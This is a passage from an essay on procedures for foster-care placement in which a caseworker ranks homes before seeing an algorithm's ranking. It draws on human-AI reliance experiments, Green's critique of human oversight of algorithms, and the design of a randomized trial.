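A caseworker can correct an algorithm's ranking only if she has her own view and knows what the model leaves out. An agency could design its placement procedure around these two conditions. The one below combines steps from earlier sections. No agency has tested the whole sequence, and the estimates of how long it takes are guesses.

### One placement from start to finish

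The ten-year-old boy whose caseworker disagreed with the algorithm about homes A to E needs a placement by this evening. At one o'clock, eight homes in the county have an open bed.

The placement unit first applies the legal and safety rules. It removes one home that has not cleared its background check, one that has reached its licensed limit and one that takes only children under five. That leaves homes A to E. The caseworker can see why the unit excluded each home, in case a record is out of date.

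She then ranks the five homes before she can open the algorithm's ranking. She may mark ties or write that she doesn't know, and she notes the fact that mattered most for each home. She ranks them A, B, C, D, E, with A first because it is near the boy's school and D fourth because the foster mother will soon be working night shifts. The software saves her ranking so that nobody can alter it.

The software then shows the algorithm's ranking, with each home's predicted chance of persistence: D 72%, B 66%, A 58%, E 45%, C 40%. It moves the dominated homes, C and E, to a separate list.

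The agency brings in a second person whenever the algorithm's top-ranked home has a predicted chance at least ten points higher than the caseworker's. Here the gap is 14 points. The second person works in the placement unit and talks to the foster parents every week. She reads the boy's file and ranks A, B and D herself before looking at the other two rankings. She telephones D and learns that no other adult will be there at night, which rules D out. She also knows that the school bus stops near B.

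The caseworker had not known about the bus. She chooses B, which neither she nor the algorithm had ranked first, because the boy can stay at his school and the model gives B a better chance than A. She writes down these reasons. Staff review the placement after 30 days, after six months and when it ends.

| Step | Error it catches | Error it misses | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apply legal and safety filters | A home the boy cannot lawfully or safely live in | A danger nobody has recorded | Almost none |
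| Caseworker ranks first | Anchoring on the algorithm's order | Her own mistakes, which she may now defend | 10 minutes |
| Remove dominated homes | A choice that both rankings put below another open home | A good home that both underrate | None |
| Second person reviews large disagreements | A fact that the caseworker or the model lacked | Mistakes on which the rankings agree | 25 minutes, plus any wait |
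| Record the reason | A choice that nobody can justify | A respectable reason that wasn't the real one | 3 minutes |
| Review outcomes | Patterns across many placements | How the boy would have done elsewhere | A few hours a month for the whole unit |

The procedure adds about 40 minutes to a placement when a second person reads the file, and about 15 minutes otherwise. The boy could lose a home during that delay if another caseworker is calling the same families. The unit could ask all three families to hold their beds for an hour while the second person reads the file.

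The only estimate of what the third step might achieve comes from Highsmith's simulation of caseworkers who match by race. In the simulation, giving priority to undominated homes raised average persistence by 7.8 percentage points, or 7 when Highsmith allowed for the forest's errors. Real caseworkers probably choose better than the simulated ones, so the actual gain would probably be smaller.

### One home free at eleven at night

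When only one home is free, there is nothing to rank. The filters still apply, since tired staff can easily overlook an unfinished background check. The caseworker then judges whether the home would be better for the child than a night in an office, and writes down her answer before she sees the model's prediction.

That order matters more under time pressure. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts gave an AI system's estimate about as much weight as their own first estimate, and the AI seemed to influence them more when they were short of time. A caseworker who sees a 31% chance of persistence might keep the boy in the office, although the model did not predict how he would do there.

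She should phone an on-call supervisor only if she has a specific worry about safety. Without that call, the night version adds perhaps five minutes. Her record must state that only one home was open, or the agency will later count the case as agreement between her and the algorithm. In the morning, staff should check how the boy and the foster parents are managing. They should not move him just because a home with a higher score has opened, since the move could do more harm than the better match would offset.

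### Whether judging first helps

The most useful recent test of judging first comes from face matching. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) asked 86 people whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. An AI system judged 92.5% of the pairs correctly. For some pairs, participants saw the AI's answer alongside the photographs. For others, they answered first, saw the AI's answer only if it disagreed with theirs, and could then change their answer.

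| Mistakes per 1,000 decisions | Saw the AI's answer at once | Answered first |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected a correct answer from the AI | 56 | 40 |
| Accepted a wrong answer after seeing it | 21 | 9 |
| Made the same mistake as the AI, so never saw its answer | – | 19 |
| Total | 77 | 68 |

The difference between the two totals could be due to chance. Answering first made people much better at resisting a wrong answer they saw. But they ended up sharing the AI's mistake 28 times in 1,000 instead of 21, because nothing prompted them to look again when their first answer matched it. An agency should therefore show caseworkers the algorithm's ranking even when it agrees with theirs, though they may still miss a shared mistake.

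*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* reports a similar result for wrong advice in two experiments in a legal setting. When an AI system's assessment was incorrect, people who judged before seeing it were more accurate than people who judged after seeing it. When the assessment was correct, seeing it before judging improved accuracy in one experiment but made no significant difference in the other, larger one.

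*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors did no better when they formed their own diagnosis before seeing a language model's. The study randomly assigned 70 physicians to see the model's diagnosis either before or after forming their own. Those who saw it first scored 85%, and those who saw it second scored 82%, up from 75% before they saw it. The difference between the groups could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the group that saw it first did 8.9 points better. But the AI alone scored at least as well as either group, so the doctors lost little accuracy by deferring to it early, whereas caseworkers don't yet have grounds to trust any placement model that much.

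Everett and colleagues also noticed that the doctors' answers seemed to influence the AI's, even though the AI had been told to analyze each case independently. The same could happen if an agency used a language model that read the caseworker's notes. The agency should keep her ranking, and any note explaining it, out of the model's input.

A drawback of judging first is that people defend what they have already said. In a small experiment reported in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale lowered the odds that people would adopt the AI's answer by 42%, after allowing for whether each answer was right. Staff in Douglas County, who reached a view before looking at the risk score, likewise tended to explain away scores they disagreed with. In a fact-checking experiment, *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance*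 (2025) found that a multi-step procedure also made people more critical of AI advice, but perhaps too reluctant to use it, and took more mental effort.

A caseworker's doubts are also easier to record before she sees any advice. In one experiment from *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), with 853 participants, people declined to answer about 35% of the time without AI advice and 1% of the time with it. Offering money for accuracy raised the second figure only to 7%. If the boy's caseworker can't choose between C and D, the agency needs to know that before she sees the algorithm's ranking.

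On this evidence, having caseworkers rank before they see the algorithm's ranking might not improve the average placement at all. It is still worth ten minutes, because without an independent ranking to compare with the algorithm's, the agency could not tell whether caseworkers agreed with the algorithm or copied it.

### Letting the algorithm make some of the matches

Under deferral, the algorithm decides some cases and leaves the rest to people. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity in Matching Tasks* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2025) presents one such system, CoMatch, and tests it on invented hospital appointments.

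CoMatch starts with a model's confidence, *f*(*i*,*r*), that person *i* will benefit from resource *r*, such as an appointment slot. It matches *n* − *b* of the *n* people waiting, choosing the set of matches with the highest total confidence without giving anyone two resources or exceeding any resource's capacity. A human then assigns the other *b* people to the resources that are left.

To find the best *b*, CoMatch tries different values on successive batches. For each batch, it picks the value with the highest sum of average result so far and a bonus, √(2 log *T* / *ν*), where *T* is the planned number of batches and *ν* is how often it has tried that value. The bonus is larger for values it has rarely tried, which helps keep it from settling too early on one that did well by chance. Since *b* can be set to leave everything or nothing to the human, the best value can't do worse on average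 than the human or the algorithm alone.

In the experiment, 800 online participants completed 6,400 tasks. Each task had 20 patients and ten time slots with room for two patients each. The algorithm first assigned up to 15 patients, and participants then had two minutes to assign the rest. Results were best when the algorithm assigned only two patients and left 18 to the participant. The best number to leave was 20 for the most successful 40% of participants, 15 for the middle 20% and 18 for the bottom 40%, though in that last group no number was reliably better than the others.

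These numbers depend heavily on the setup. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues deliberately gave participants more accurate information than the algorithm had, and displayed it as a grid in shades of green. Participants had to assign patients to slots quickly, but they did not have to judge how well each patient suited each slot. A caseworker's information about foster homes may or may not be better than a model's, and she has no similar display showing how well each child suits each home.

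The system can also leave the children who are hardest to place with the worst choice of homes. Suppose a boy has a 90% chance of staying in Home 1 and 85% in Home 2, while a girl has a 60% chance in Home 1 and 10% in Home 2. If CoMatch makes one match and defers the other, it puts the boy in Home 1 because that match has the highest confidence. The caseworker can then offer the girl only Home 2. The expected number of lasting placements is 1.0, compared with 1.45 if the children swapped homes. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that their method learns how many decisions to defer but not which ones would benefit most from human judgment.

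It is safer to let people make every foster-care match and use the model's confidence to decide which cases need a second person, as in the boy's placement. This still has a weakness, because the model's confidence can be very high when its data are wrong.

### A data error

Suppose a software update attaches each home's record to a different home. The algorithm's order for the boy becomes E, C, D, B, A, while his caseworker's is still A, B, C, D, E. Her first choice passes the filter, but the rankings differ enough that a second person has to review the case. One case might not be enough to show that the model is broken. But if a fifth of placements needed a second person last week and four-fifths need one today, staff should stop using the algorithm's rankings until someone has checked the data. The agency should decide in advance what share of placements will trigger this stop, or the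 second person could spend days reviewing disagreements caused by bad data.

A smaller error is harder to notice. Suppose one wrong entry moves only B, from second place to last place on the algorithm's ranking. A is now above B on both rankings, so the filter removes B, the home that the boy's caseworker eventually chose. More generally, the filter keeps a home that is last on one ranking only if it is first on the other. Staff should therefore skim the list of dominated homes before they choose, and restore any that the caseworker ranked near the top.

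### A biased caseworker

Suppose the algorithm works but the caseworker ranks single foster parents last for every child. If the algorithm ranks one of their homes first, that home stays on the list and a second person may ask about it. If the algorithm ranks the home second, the filter removes it, and her bias looks like agreement with the algorithm.

The saved rankings can show whether a caseworker ranks single foster parents lower than her colleagues do. Suppose she puts them in the bottom half of her list in 27 cases out of 30, while her colleagues do so half of the time. If she ranked as they do, chance would produce 27 or more such cases about four times in a million. But she may work mostly with children who need two adults at home, so the comparison is fair only if she and her colleagues place children with similar needs.

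Child-protection offices in Michigan come close to this when they assign each new case to the next investigator in line. *Mechanism Reform for Task Allocation* (Baron, Lombardo and colleagues, 2024) uses this near-random assignment to estimate how accurately each investigator decides which children need foster care. A foster-care agency that assigned new children to caseworkers by rotation could compare the caseworkers' rankings in the same way. Someone should still ask a caseworker for her reasons before calling a pattern in her rankings a bias.

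### A bias that both rankings share

The procedure fails when the caseworker and the model have learned the same mistake. Suppose that for years the county sent boys with behavior problems to foster parents over 60 only late at night, when no other home was open. Many of those placements broke down, partly because the boys arrived exhausted and the foster parents had no time to prepare. New caseworkers heard from colleagues that older foster parents can't cope with such boys, and the model learned the same pattern from the records.

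Suppose also that the boy in the example has behavior problems, and that the foster parents in C and E are over 60. The software removed C and E because both rankings put A above them. The second person never considered them, and nobody had to give a reason for passing them over. If the boy does well in B, the model's prediction will look accurate, and if he doesn't, reviewers will look for mistakes about B. C or E may have been better for him, but no step in the procedure would reveal it.

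Agreement between the two rankings is reassuring only if the caseworker and the algorithm tend to make different mistakes. Suppose each picks the worse of two homes 20% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, they agree on the better home in 64% of cases and on the worse one in 4%, so they are wrong in about 6% of the cases where they agree (4/68). If they always make the same mistakes, they agree in every case and are wrong in 20%, the same error rate as either ranking alone.

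To find a shared bias, an agency has to look outside the two rankings. It can list the licensed homes that rarely receive a child and check what they have in common. It can have a second person review a random sample of cases where the rankings agreed, preferably someone from another county who did not learn the job from the same colleagues. It can compare older and younger foster parents using only nights when one home was open, since nobody then chose between homes. That comparison is imperfect, because the last home open at night may differ from others, but it does not penalize older foster parents for receiving only the late arrivals.

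### Whether human oversight makes a bad tool look safe

Green (2021) would see a danger in the whole procedure. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, he surveyed 41 policies that rely on people to oversee algorithms. Twenty restrict fully automated decisions, fourteen stress that staff have discretion, and seven require human input to be "meaningful". He argues that people mostly can't do what these policies expect, because they follow wrong advice, reject good advice, and give more weight to whatever the algorithm measures. Agencies adopt an algorithm because they expect it to predict better than their staff, then ask the same staff to judge when it is wrong.

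His second argument is that the promise of human oversight reassures the public, so a flawed tool gets less scrutiny than it would if no one oversaw it. When something goes wrong, leaders can blame the person who used the tool. After a face-recognition match led Detroit police to arrest the wrong man, the police chief blamed sloppy investigation, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. A foster-care director could likewise tell a judge that caseworkers always make the final choice. If a placement went badly, the director could then blame the caseworker, whether they had followed the ranking or overridden it.

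Recent experiments support part of his case. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode an AI's advice in 30.5% of trials, and in about two-thirds of those overrides the advice had been correct. Always following the advice would have made them right in at least 11 more trials out of 100. More detailed explanations did not help them tell good advice from bad. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds that a person who must approve every decision tends to approve them without scrutiny when there are many.

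The evidence is less one-sided in child welfare. Two randomized trials found benefits from giving staff a risk score, and Green himself notes that screeners in Allegheny County overrode many of the algorithm's errors. He also accepts that asking people for a preliminary decision first can help. But none of these results involved ranking foster homes, so they aren't enough to defend the procedure.

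The best reply accepts most of what Green says but changes the caseworker's role. The agency should have to show that caseworkers and the algorithm together place children better than caseworkers do now, and stop using the algorithm if they don't. It should not offer the caseworker's final say as proof that the algorithm is safe. This is close to Green's own proposal, under which an agency must justify an algorithm in public, test how people use it before adopting it, get approval from an accountable body, and keep tracking overrides afterwards.

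The full procedure would not yet meet Green's criteria. He recommends leaving a decision entirely to people when it requires a lot of discretion and the algorithm has not proved trustworthy. Foster placement requires a lot of discretion, and no published test has shown that a model can identify the best home for a particular child. An agency could start with the steps that need no algorithm, such as ranking several homes, recording reasons and asking a second person. It could also run the model during this period but hide the rankings from anyone placing a child.

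If the model later proves good enough to use in real decisions, the caseworker must be able to oversee it. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) cites four requirements: the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant information, self-control, and the right intentions. A caseworker with only one open home can't change the outcome. One who doesn't know which facts the model uses lacks relevant information, and one in her fourteenth hour of work may lack self-control. Her intentions are at risk if her manager counts overrides against her. To keep responsibility with the leadership, each placement record could name the official who approved the model.

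One part of Green's objection remains, his argument that effective oversight can make an unjust system harder to oppose. Someone who thinks the state takes too many children from their parents could make the same argument about better matching, and evidence about which placements last would not answer it.

### Finding out whether the procedure works

An agency could begin by saving both rankings for several months while showing caseworkers only their own. For each placement, it should record the open and excluded homes, the model version, the home the caseworker chose and why, and any refusals by foster parents. These records would show how often the rankings differ, whether data errors are common, and how well the model predicts caseworkers' placements. They would not show whether the algorithm's first choices would have been better, because the agency can observe outcomes only for placements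 that were made (the selective labels problem).

To learn that, the agency has to introduce the procedure for some children and not others. Randomizing by child would be simplest, but the children compete for the same homes. If the procedure sends one child to the best home, a child in the comparison group can't have it, which makes the procedure look better than it is. Caseworkers would also apply what they learned from the algorithm to their other cases. The agency would do better to randomize whole offices that do not share homes. If every office will eventually use the procedure, the agency can randomize the order in which they start and compare offices that have started with those still waiting.

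Some offices should use the ranking form, the written reasons and the second person without the algorithm. Otherwise, the agency might credit the algorithm with an improvement that came from making caseworkers compare several homes.

Such a trial would have to be large. Suppose half of placements persist now and the agency wants to detect a rise to 55%. With the usual standards (a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect), the number of placements needed in each group is:

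*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.55 × 0.45) / 0.05² ≈ 1,560

This assumes that the agency randomizes individual placements. Placements in the same office tend to turn out alike because they share supervisors and foster parents, so randomizing whole offices would require more placements. With 100 placements per office and a correlation of only 0.02 between their outcomes, the required number roughly triples, to about 4,650 placements or 47 offices in each group. Few counties could manage that alone, so several would have to run a joint trial. They would also wait months or years to learn whether each placement lasted, though they could count moves within 90 days much sooner.

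A lottery between homes could help the agency answer a narrower question. If the boy's caseworker and the second person had found A and B equally suitable, they could have let a computer pick one at random instead of choosing on a hunch. After many such draws, the agency could compare, for example, homes near the child's school with homes where the foster parents have more experience. Those pairs would be free of the selective labels problem, because nothing about the child would have influenced which of the two homes he got. But the agency would learn nothing about homes that staff never consider equal to the others, so it would not uncover the bias against older foster parents.

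The ethical case for the lottery is that it sends no child to a home that anyone involved believes is worse. That distinguishes it from deliberately showing staff wrong scores, which researchers in another field rejected as unethical. If staff can't tell which home is better, choosing by hunch gives the child no advantage, and staff learn nothing that could help the next child.

One objection to drawing lots is that it puts the boy in an experiment he did not ask to join and cannot refuse. He or his parents may feel that it treats the choice of his home as trivial. Staff who need more cases for the study might also start to call homes equal when they aren't. Even when an agency considers two homes equal, a child who has met one of the families may disagree.

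The lottery is defensible with strict limits. A computer should choose between the homes only if the boy's wishes, and his parents' where appropriate, don't settle the choice. The caseworker should record that the homes are equal before she knows whether the case will enter the lottery, and she should be free to withdraw the boy at any time. An ethics board outside the agency should approve the plan, and no one's performance review should depend on how many children take part.
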